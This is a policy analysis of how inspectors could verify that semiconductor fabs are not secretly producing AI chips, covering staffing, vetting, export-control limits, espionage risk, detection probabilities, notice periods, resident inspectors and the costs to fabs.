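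Customers' quality auditors check how a fab makes their products. ESCC, the European system for approving electronic parts for spacecraft, has a survey checklist that starts with an interview on arrival, covers the control of drawings, incoming materials and production, and includes a survey of the manufacturing line. A fab inspection would follow a similar outline, although the auditors look for poor quality instead of hidden wafers. Plants often restrict recording. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that some plants of the circuit-board maker AT&S strictly ban cameras.

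Texas Instruments answers its customers' most common audit questions in a standard document. Every three years, its own auditors check all its manufacturing processes on every shift that runs them, along with a sample of shift handovers. At least one chipmaker therefore questions night-shift staff as a normal part of its audits.

The US trusted foundry programme comes closer to an inspector's concerns. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a US military agency, accredits companies that make chips for sensitive equipment. Its assessors look at how a company protects designs and tracks chips from one stage to the next. But the company applies for the accreditation and, like the assessors, wants to keep intruders out.

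Engineers who review buildings and utilities also make short visits. AMTS, a consultancy, describes a three- to four-day review of a semiconductor facility by specialists in fab operations, architecture, and process, mechanical and electrical engineering. The client supplied earlier reports and audits before the team arrived. Insurers' engineers make similar visits to look for fire and gas hazards or weak points in the power supply.

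Outsiders generally enter a fab by invitation, and government safety inspectors are the main exception. In the United States, these inspectors normally arrive without notice and may take photographs and samples, but they must protect trade secrets. An owner can insist that they obtain a warrant.

The table shows typical arrangements. Apart from AMTS's figure, the lengths of stay are estimates.

| Visitor | Access | Length of stay | Notice | What they may record |
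|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's service engineer | Inside the company's own machines | Permanent, in shifts | None for staff on site, but the fab schedules machine time | Machine data, in confidence |
| Customer's quality auditor | The line and records for the customer's product | One to five days | Agreed in advance | Notes; often no photographs |
| Trusted foundry assessor | Security arrangements and tracking records | Several days | Agreed in advance | Notes, under security rules |
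| Facilities or insurance engineer | Utilities, sub-fab and safety systems | One to four days | Agreed in advance | Notes and drawings; photographs with permission |
| US workplace safety inspector | Areas relevant to a hazard | Hours to several days | Usually none | Photographs and samples |

These visits are good evidence that outsiders can work safely in a fab at any hour and stay for years, but poor evidence that they would notice an undeclared run. A fab welcomes the service engineer because an idle lithography machine costs it money, and it welcomes the auditor because it wants the customer's order. Neither has a reason to ask whose wafers are in the next pod, and a fab could end the visits of anyone who did. The safety inspector needs no invitation, but looks for hazards that the fab usually has little reason to disguise.

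### How many inspectors, and how long would they train?

There is no settled list of the fabs an agreement would cover. A rough estimate is 40 to 60 fabs for advanced logic chips and the memory that AI processors need, depending on whether connected buildings count as one. The next table assumes 50 fabs and a team of six. It also assumes that each visit takes five working days per person, including travel, preparation and the report, and that each inspector works 200 days a year.

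| Inspection pattern | Inspectors needed worldwide |
|---|---|
| One visit to each fab a month | 90 |
| One visit to each fab a week | 390 |
| Four inspectors in each fab day and night | About 1,100 |

The IAEA covers the world's declared nuclear sites with a few hundred inspectors, so the first two patterns, monthly and weekly visits, would need no more inspectors than an existing agency has. They also need few people in each speciality. Monthly visits would take 15 process integration engineers and weekly visits 65, while TSMC's Arizona site alone has around 3,000 staff. Harack and colleagues see scale as the main remaining problem with using human inspectors for AI hardware, because there are millions of AI chips to check. Fabs are much easier to cover because there are so few of them.

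New IAEA inspectors start with an introductory course of about three months and then gain experience in the field. A similar course could teach an experienced fab engineer to interview people and handle evidence. Teaching an experienced inspector to judge a process sequence would take years, so a treaty body should recruit engineers for the technical posts and train them to inspect.

Inspectors could practise on real machines without disturbing a working fab. ASML said at the press conference on its 2025 results that around 400 employees a day train at one of its centres, on the machines its customers use. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one group looks for ways to hide a violation and another for ways to catch it. In a fab, the owner could disguise a known number of lots and let trainees look for them. This would also measure how often experts recognise a hidden pod, which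 so far has only been guessed.

A first group of inspectors might be ready in nine months if governments lent the staff, which fits Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year for setting up fab inspections. Hiring on the open market would probably take longer because chipmakers also want these people.

Some knowledge will be hard to find outside the inspected country. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, October 2026) reported that China's leading chipmakers might receive a Chinese-built advanced lithography machine by the end of the year. Few if any foreigners will have worked on it. An agreement should therefore require toolmakers in every member state to train inspectors on each new model and disclose its speed.

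### Conflicts of interest, pay and vetoes

Almost every qualified candidate has a past or future employer with a stake in the result. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, so nearly everyone who knows them well has worked for ASML or one of its customers. A former TSMC engineer might be too lenient at TSMC and too suspicious at Samsung. An engineer who hopes to work for SMIC later has a reason to be lenient there.

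Cooling-off periods can reduce these conflicts when inspectors join and when they leave. For their first three years, new inspectors could stay out of fabs run by their former employer or its direct rivals. This would leave some specialists with few fabs to visit, so the treaty body would need a larger pool of inspectors than the table suggests. Departing inspectors could agree not to work for any chipmaker or toolmaker for two years, but that would deter applicants unless the body kept paying inspectors during those years.

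Governments could afford to pay inspectors salaries that compete with industry, followed by two years of paid leave after they finish serving. If 90 inspectors each served seven years, about 13 would leave a year and 26 would be on paid leave at any time. At $300,000 each, the serving inspectors would cost $27 million a year and those on leave about $8 million, while a single new fab costs more than $10 billion. Paying inspectors on an ordinary civil-service scale would save very little and lose many of the best candidates.

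Retired engineers have less to gain from a future employer. ASML says the loss of knowledge when experienced engineers retire is a problem in maintaining its older machines, so some people with rare skills are leaving the industry anyway. Their knowledge of the newest processes would fade within a few years, but they could still lead teams, read machine logs and train others. Any who own shares in their old company should have to sell them.

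States will want to reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a state can refuse a proposed inspector in writing within 30 days of receiving the list of names. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect after 30 days and cannot remove that person from a team once the state has been notified of the team's visit. Without this last rule, a state could delay an inspection by objecting to an inspector on the team.

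A state can still deprive a team of expertise by vetoing inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for the country, according to the IAEA's director general. A fab agreement would be more vulnerable. If it had only 15 process integration engineers and a state rejected 13, the remaining two would have to do every visit there, and the state could study their habits or put pressure on them. States should have to accept a minimum number of inspectors in each speciality, perhaps eight, or lose the right to refuse more.

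### May Americans inspect advanced Chinese fabs?

American experts would also have to comply with US export controls. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires Americans to get a licence to ship, deliver or service equipment that they know a Chinese company's fab will use to make advanced chips. This applies even if the equipment itself is outside US export controls. The government will normally refuse the licence.

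The rule does not list inspection as a controlled activity. It applies to people who authorise shipments, deliver items or service them, and it excludes activities not directly related to providing or servicing specific items. An American inspector who only looks, counts and asks questions would probably not need a licence, but might need one to help a technician repair a tool during the visit.

Two other parts of the rule make the position less certain. The first exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese company has majority ownership. A treaty body may not count as a company, so its staff could not safely rely on this exemption. The second is a broader ban on any service that a person knows may benefit military-intelligence users in China and several other countries, which might matter if a fab supplied such a user.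 US government employees on official duty are exempt from this ban, so Americans on loan from their government would be safer than those the treaty body hired directly.

The rule seems not to have changed since August. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the export rule that took effect on 19 November and lists no change to these restrictions. But companies have reason to be cautious. Payne and Sivakumar write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that US officials are paying more attention to servicing and to support by Americans. They cite Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that agreed to pay about $252 million over alleged exports linked to China. A toolmaker's lawyers would probably not let an American engineer join an inspection just because the rule could be read to allow it.

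Tighter controls could also shrink the pool of foreign experts who know Chinese fabs. Chiu says American and allied companies still service chipmaking tools in China and that this speeds up China's work on its own lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends restricting ASML's servicing of certain lithography machines already in Chinese fabs. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a move in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual US defence bill. Whatever its merits as an export control, ending this servicing would mean that in a few years hardly any outsiders had recent experience of the fabs they were supposed to inspect.

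An agreement should include a short written exemption for named inspectors, covering observation, sampling and the questions they need to ask. It should also forbid them from giving the fab technical help. Other member states would need to make matching exceptions to their own secrecy laws.

### The inspector as a possible spy

An inspector with the skills to recognise a disguised production run could probably recognise a trade secret too. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors at sensitive sites notice more than their task requires, even when they don't intend to spy. They consider this risk manageable in data centres, where unaided senses reveal little beyond the building's layout and equipment. The risk is broadly similar for an inspector counting pods in a fab's aisle. But a process integration engineer reading lot histories would see the order of the steps, and might immediately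 notice one that a competitor had not thought of.

Fear that inspectors will learn secrets has damaged inspection regimes before. Harack and colleagues cite it as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, since inspectors would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology companies. They also write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he worried they would learn about the security forces protecting his regime. A state that refuses an expert may therefore be protecting a real secret unrelated to the agreement.

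AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) treats the problem as less serious in AI companies. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to their code and internal messages. It argues that this would change little because those companies already leak so much. Staff move between them, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign states can bribe employees or break into networks.

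The argument is weaker for fabs. TSMC controls even the paper that leaves its cleanrooms, and China's chipmakers could learn more from TSMC than TSMC could from them, so the losses would be unequal. But a process secret is less useful without the machines to carry it out, and China cannot buy EUV machines. Copying a whole process from memory would also be very hard. The former Samsung researcher in the earlier case had to write the steps down. The more realistic danger is that an expert remembers two or three good ideas, which no search at the exit can prevent.

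The best protection is to show the most knowledgeable person the least information. Harack and colleagues describe an "assessor", who judges compliance from selected information inside a tightly controlled facility. A process integration engineer could work this way in a locked room at the fab, without a phone or notebook. The lot histories would show the type and order of steps but hide temperatures, gas mixtures and times. The engineer would report only whether each lot matched its declared product, and would never assess a competing company. Colleagues who knew less about the process would open the pods.

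Teams with members from both the United States and China would make a finding more credible because neither side could dismiss it as the other's invention. They would do little to protect a fab's secrets, since the owner of an American fab fears having a Chinese engineer inside it. Nationals of rival states are better suited to interviewing people and handling evidence than to reading process records, which should be left to others.

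Experts from third countries are the obvious choice to inspect fabs, but few are neutral. Many of the best candidates are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies supply or compete with the fabs under inspection. The American rule exempts employees of companies from friendly countries, so China might reasonably conclude that experts from those countries are on the American side. Less involved countries have fewer people who know leading-edge production. They could send engineers for training, but that would take years and might make them attractive to recruiters and spies.

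AI could reduce the number of people who see a fab's secrets. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors at AI companies could have AI agents read company data and flag possible violations for people to review. In a fab, an AI system on a sealed computer could compare every lot history with the declared products and give inspectors only the ID numbers of suspicious lots. Inspectors with modest process knowledge could then find the pods holding those lots and have them opened. ASML already uses AI to diagnose faults in its machines, but it says that engineers check the results and that complex systems such as EUV still depend heavily on human expertise.

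Today's AI systems should be able to read the records, but that doesn't establish that the records are true. A cheat with a copy of the system could adjust false records until they passed. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among good verification practices. Under this approach, both sides could examine the computer and the limits on what it sends out, but only the treaty body would know which patterns the system was checking for in a given month.

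With the system, an expert would need to examine only the lots it flagged. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, in lots of 25, starts 2,000 lots. If the system flagged 1% of them, the expert would read 20 lot histories a month, and the fab would not have to show the other 1,980 to any human inspector.

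## How often, and with how little warning, could inspectors come?

Even a skilled team would miss a hidden run on most visits, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. An agreement would need to set how often they come and how much warning the fab gets. More visits would give inspectors more chances to find a run, but a fab that always had a week's warning could prepare for every one. Shorter notice would give it less time to hide the run.

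### How repeated visits add up

Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, on average *λ* times a month, and each visit has a chance *q* of noticing a run that is under way. Over *T* months, the expected number of successful visits is *λqT*. Now divide the *T* months into a large number *n* of short intervals. The chance of a successful visit in any one interval is *λqT*/*n*, so the chance of none at all is (1 − *λqT*/*n*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*λqT*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of catching the run is therefore:

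*P* = 1 − exp(−*λqT*)

The earlier team, which opens 40 pods and recognises half the hidden ones, had *q* = 0.18. The table compares it with a team that recognises one hidden pod in twenty, which gives *q* = 0.02.

| Average frequency | Chance per visit | Chance of catching a three-month run | Chance of catching a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 18% | 42% | 88% |
| Weekly | 18% | 90% | Above 99% |
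| Monthly | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| Weekly | 2% | 23% | 65% |

*T* is the number of months in which the fab starts hidden wafers. Few of these wafers are in the building at first, which lowers the chance of detection per visit, but the last ones stay for about three months after the starts stop. The two effects roughly cancel out.

A fab could lower its chance of being caught by processing the hidden wafers faster. If they went through in half the usual time, 30 hidden pods would be in the building at once instead of 60. The chance of detection per visit would fall to about 9.5%, and inspectors visiting monthly would catch a one-year run 68% of the time.

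The formula also gives the average time before inspectors catch a continuing run, which is 1/(*λq*) months. With monthly visits and *q* = 0.18, that is about five and a half months. At the earlier example's rate of 32,500 large dies a month, the fab would have started about 180,000 dies by then. With *q* = 0.02, the average is 50 months, and the fab would have started 1.6 million dies.

The weaker team would need nine visits a month to match the stronger team's results from one. For 50 fabs, that would raise the number of inspectors from 90 to 810. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes each visit has an independent chance of detection, while a good disguise works every time. Suppose the 2% is an average over two kinds of run. One run in ten is carelessly disguised, and inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing it on each visit. The other nine have false labels that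 inspectors will never detect. Monthly visits for a year would then catch 9% of all runs, instead of 21%, and no number of visits could catch more than 10%. It would be better to spend the money on raising *q*, for example by comparing wafers with the declared masks.

### Random visits or visits on suspicion?

Exactly twelve visits a year, at *q* = 0.18, would catch a one-year run 91% of the time, slightly more often than random visits averaging one a month. Random visits sometimes leave long gaps, with a 5% chance that none will fall in a given three months. But operators who know their fab will get one visit each month can relax as soon as that visit is over. If the timing is fully random, a visit is equally likely on any day, even the day after an inspection.

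A cap on visits would weaken this protection. If the agreement allowed only twelve a year and inspectors had used them all by September, the fab could not be inspected again until January. A cap of 20 would limit visits in only about 1% of years.

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That is a little over two per facility, and at that rate inspectors with *q* = 0.18 would have only a 34% chance of catching a one-year run. The IAEA visits its most sensitive plants much more often, and an advanced fab would be comparable to those.

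An agreement could instead allow inspections only when someone suspects a violation, but past experience suggests that these inspections may not happen when they are needed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection, the formal kind that follows an accusation, when the suspect has a powerful ally. They want unusual data to trigger inspections automatically. Baker describes a similar problem with the IAEA's special inspections, which require credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not carry one out even after Israel bombed a building in Syria that news outlets suspected of being a reactor. A fab agreement should therefore set a minimum number of random visits that need no justification, and allow extra ones when there is evidence of a violation.

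A waiting period for finished wafers would make random visits more useful. Baker suggests that data centres and chip stores could be required to keep chips for a minimum time before shipping them, so that inspectors can always find some that have recently arrived. If a fab kept finished wafers for a week, random monthly visits would have a 21% chance of happening while any given wafer was still there, and random weekly visits a 63% chance. The fab would have to keep falsely labelled wafers too, because it has declared them, and inspectors could recognise them more easily once their pattern was complete.

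### What could a fab hide after a warning?

The times in this table are rough estimates for a large fab whose managers have planned for an inspection.

| Warning | What the fab could conceal | What inspectors could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Move pods to a stocker or across a bridge; change the screens | The pods, in a different place |
| Hours | Put lots on hold or relabel them; swap pod tags; send finished wafers and masks away | Most unfinished wafers, and all the tools |
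| Days | Clear a bay; take unfinished wafers off site; disconnect small tools | Large tools, and the pipes and power that served the small ones |
| Weeks | Remove large tools and put ordinary equipment in their place | Delivery records, and employees who remember |

Some of these tricks could disrupt production. Unfinished wafers may spoil outside the fab, and an owner would not remove an EUV machine before every visit when it takes 14 weeks to bring one into production. But even with no warning, a fab would have time for everything in the first row, because the guards will see the inspectors arrive, and inspectors who have already done the safety training still need 35 to 70 minutes to get from the gate to the floor.

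Under its standard agreements, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with the most sensitive material and a week at most others, although it may make some visits unannounced. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, normally requires 24 hours' notice, but only two hours when inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check and want to see another part of it.

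With 24 hours' notice, a fab could relabel lots, send masks away and start to clear a bay. Two hours' notice, plus the time inspectors spend at the gate, would give it about three hours, enough to relabel lots but probably not to empty a bay. Two-hour notice works only because the inspectors are already there. A team flying in from abroad needs visas and a flight, which the host government may know about days in advance.

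Inspectors could wait until they had arrived in the country to name the site, as US-Russian treaties such as New START allowed. This would work well in a country with ten fabs, since all ten would have to prepare for an inspection of one, but it would achieve little in a country with a single fab.

The agreement could also help inspectors detect last-minute changes. Every hour, the fab could send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of its complete list of lots, products and pod locations, which would commit the fab to that list without revealing it. On arrival, inspectors would ask for the last list made before the warning and compare it with the current one. Thousands of pods would have moved, but few lots should have changed product, and the fab would have to explain each one that had. This comparison would not catch a lot that had been falsely labeled from the start.

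How much notice inspectors should give depends on the task. Inspectors who want to draw pods should come unannounced. For a survey of large tools, 24 hours' notice would do little harm and would give the fab time to find an engineer who can answer questions.

### What happened when American officials asked to visit

The United States has long tried to check what Chinese companies do with equipment it allows them to buy. China had frustrated these checks for years, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a report from USINFO, the US government's information service. In April 2004, the two governments agreed on procedures for inspection visits. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) announced the understanding without giving its terms, which are classified.

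The understanding did not settle the matter. Under a policy the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in October 2022, if a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, the company goes on the Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. If the government still does not cooperate, a further 60-day process can put the company on the stricter Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Sixty days is long enough to carry out everything in the concealment table. Where each visit needs the host government's consent, a delay in giving it matters far more than whether inspectors give two hours' notice or 24.

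The number of checks rose after the new policy. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 84 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in each of fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The policy began a week into fiscal 2023. The threat of listing may explain much of the rise, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier.

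Those 642 checks covered about 7 in every 100,000 exports. The checks were on all kinds of goods, so the total does not show how many took place in fabs.

The auditors found that American officials had never carried out 23 of the checks and had left another 76 open past the bureau's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their software could not send reminders. Staff had also failed to put the Chinese companies on an internal watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results.

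Missing 23 visits out of 642 would barely change the formula's results. Leaving a suspicious result unread for a year would be much worse, because a hidden run could be over by then. A treaty body should have to report overdue visits and unresolved findings to all its members.

### On-site reviews at foreign-owned fabs

The Validated End-User programme, which began in 2007, is the closest the United States has come to a standing right to visit Chinese fabs. It lets approved companies import controlled equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules require them to allow reviews of their records, including on-site reviews, whenever the bureau asks. When deciding whom to approve, officials also consider whether a company agrees to visits by US government representatives.

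These terms are much weaker than those a fab inspection would need. The rule sets no notice period and no minimum number of visits, and it gives officials no right to open a pod. The on-site reviews it requires mainly cover certificates and reports about the imported goods.

Inspectors also needed the government's agreement, not just the company's. *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the United States had no specific agreement with China for these reviews and had not finished the procedures for conducting them. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China. The Commerce Department disagreed, arguing that it could use the 2004 understanding. But Export Law Blog reported that China was not letting American investigators into the approved companies' sites, and quoted an official who said the programme would be fixed or ended before 20 January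 2009. China's commerce ministry agreed to site visits early that year, according to China Business Review, and the bureau began approving companies again.

In this case, and perhaps in 2023, access improved after refusing inspections began to have consequences. Two cases are weak evidence, but they support automatically penalizing blocked visits instead of negotiating each visit.

In 2023 Washington expanded the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers import most American equipment for their Chinese fabs without licences. Two years later it revoked this status for Samsung's fab, SK hynix's fab, and a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought (Federal Register, 2025). The change took effect on 31 December 2025, and TSMC said its Nanjing fab would lose its status the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

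In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised licences for running the existing fabs, but not for expanding or upgrading them. Samsung and SK hynix then received annual licences for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). The companies no longer have a standing duty under the programme to accept on-site reviews, but licences can carry their own conditions, and officials can still ask for ordinary post-shipment checks.

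The dispute in late 2026 is over SK hynix's request for more American tools for an empty part of the Dalian plant called Mod B. In November the Commerce Department was holding the request without formally refusing it, according to *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026). Officials fear that the tools could expand the plant's capacity or allow it to upgrade, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026). The licences had still not arrived on 6 December, and an SK hynix subsidiary had scrapped a $45 billion investment in New York that the extra production was meant to help finance, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). There seems to be no public announcement yet about annual licences for 2027.

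Regular inspections might have let the department approve the tools, on condition that inspectors could check what Mod B made. Without a reliable way to check, refusing the equipment is safer for Washington, and the company bears the cost. Some fab owners therefore have a commercial reason to want inspectors.

### Should inspectors live beside the fab?

Resident inspectors would remove the warning that travel gives a site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. Its rules require the owner to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. A fab agreement should copy both rules. Everyone in a cleanroom wears similar suits, so an unannounced inspector would be hard to spot across a large hall, though the badge system would still record the entry and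 the escort would know.

American slaughterhouses have a stricter system. Federal inspectors must examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, so the line cannot run without them. The equivalent in a fab would be to open every finished pod. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month finishes about 2,000 pods, or 67 a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would occupy one sorter for about 11 hours a day, which is feasible. However, a pod missing from the fab's list would never reach the sorter. Resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, who can go where they like, are better suited to finding unlisted pods.

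Residents also use their time more efficiently than visitors. In the earlier staffing estimate, each visit took five working days per person for one day on the floor. A pair of residents could instead work one shift every day, at varying hours, and open ten pods a shift. If each inspector worked 200 days a year, this would take four people per fab, or about 200 for 50 fabs.

| Pattern | Inspectors for 50 fabs | Pods opened per fab per month | Chance of catching the run within a month |
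|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 90 | 40 | 16% |
| Weekly visits | 390 | About 170 | 54% |
| Resident pair | About 200 | 300 | 78% |

The last column assumes a run already at full size and inspectors who recognise half the hidden pods they open. A pair would have fewer skills than a team of six, but even if they recognised only a quarter of those pods, their chance would be 53%, about the same as weekly visits with twice as many inspectors. Inspecting ten pods would take less than two hours of a shift, leaving time to check tools and talk to staff.

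The main danger with resident inspectors is that they grow too friendly with the people they inspect, or too used to the place to notice a change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector normally stays at one plant. Moving inspectors between fabs would be better than dismissing them after a fixed term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years.

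Governments might resist having foreign inspectors stationed permanently beside their most valuable factories, but Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for an AI agreement, with inspectors at first having continuing physical access to AI chips in data centres. A host could still expel resident inspectors, just as it can block visiting ones. Baker notes that the United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the pandemic and that Russia later suspended its participation altogether. But an expulsion would be immediately obvious, whereas a postponed visit can look like an administrative delay.

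The best arrangement is probably two resident inspectors at each fab, with specialists visiting a few times a year to read lot histories and check masks. If a host refused resident inspectors, weekly visits would be an expensive second choice.

### What would it cost the fab?

A one-day visit by six inspectors would take an estimated 50 hours of staff time. Two escorts on the floor and two hosts for the inspectors working in offices would spend 28 hours, a sorter operator seven, interviews would take five, and preparation and records ten. Monthly visits would take 600 hours a year and weekly visits 2,600. Two resident inspectors, with one escort and some help at the sorter, would require about 3,500 hours a year. Staff at a site with 3,000 employees work more than five million hours a year, so even resident inspectors would take up less than 0.1% of that time.

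Stopping production would cost far more than inspectors' salaries. Baker's cost estimate assumes that the average nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would lose about 3,300 wafers in two days. At an illustrative $15,000 per wafer, that is $50 million, compared with $27 million a year in salaries for all 90 inspectors in the monthly pattern. Inspectors should therefore never have the power to halt a whole line for a routine check, and they would have little need to. Holding 40 pods for an hour would delay 1,000 wafers by one hour, and each wafer takes about three months to make.

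Owners could reply that some wafers can't wait even an hour. For example, a freshly cleaned surface starts to oxidise in air, so fabs set time limits between certain steps. This is a good reason not to open a pod between those steps, but the inspectors could seal it or keep it in sight, let it go through the next step, and open it afterwards.

An accident at the sorter could also ruin a pod of wafers worth $375,000. If that happened once in every thousand openings, monthly visits would destroy about $180,000 of wafers a year at each fab. The treaty body could pay for these losses from a common fund, which would also remove an excuse for refusing to open pods.

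Owners may worry more about their competitors, because a fab that is hosting customers or installing a new machine on the day of an inspection will be at a disadvantage if its rivals can choose their inspection dates. The agreement should therefore set the same average inspection frequency for every fab of the same type, and require the number of visits to be published after each year ends.

An owner whose fab has passed every inspection will ask for fewer of them. Whether that is reasonable depends on *q*, the chance that a single visit detects hidden production. At *q* = 0.18, a fab that made hidden wafers all year would have only a 12% chance of passing every monthly visit, so a clean year is some evidence of compliance. At *q* = 0.02, it would have a 79% chance, and a clean record would be a poor reason to inspect less often.
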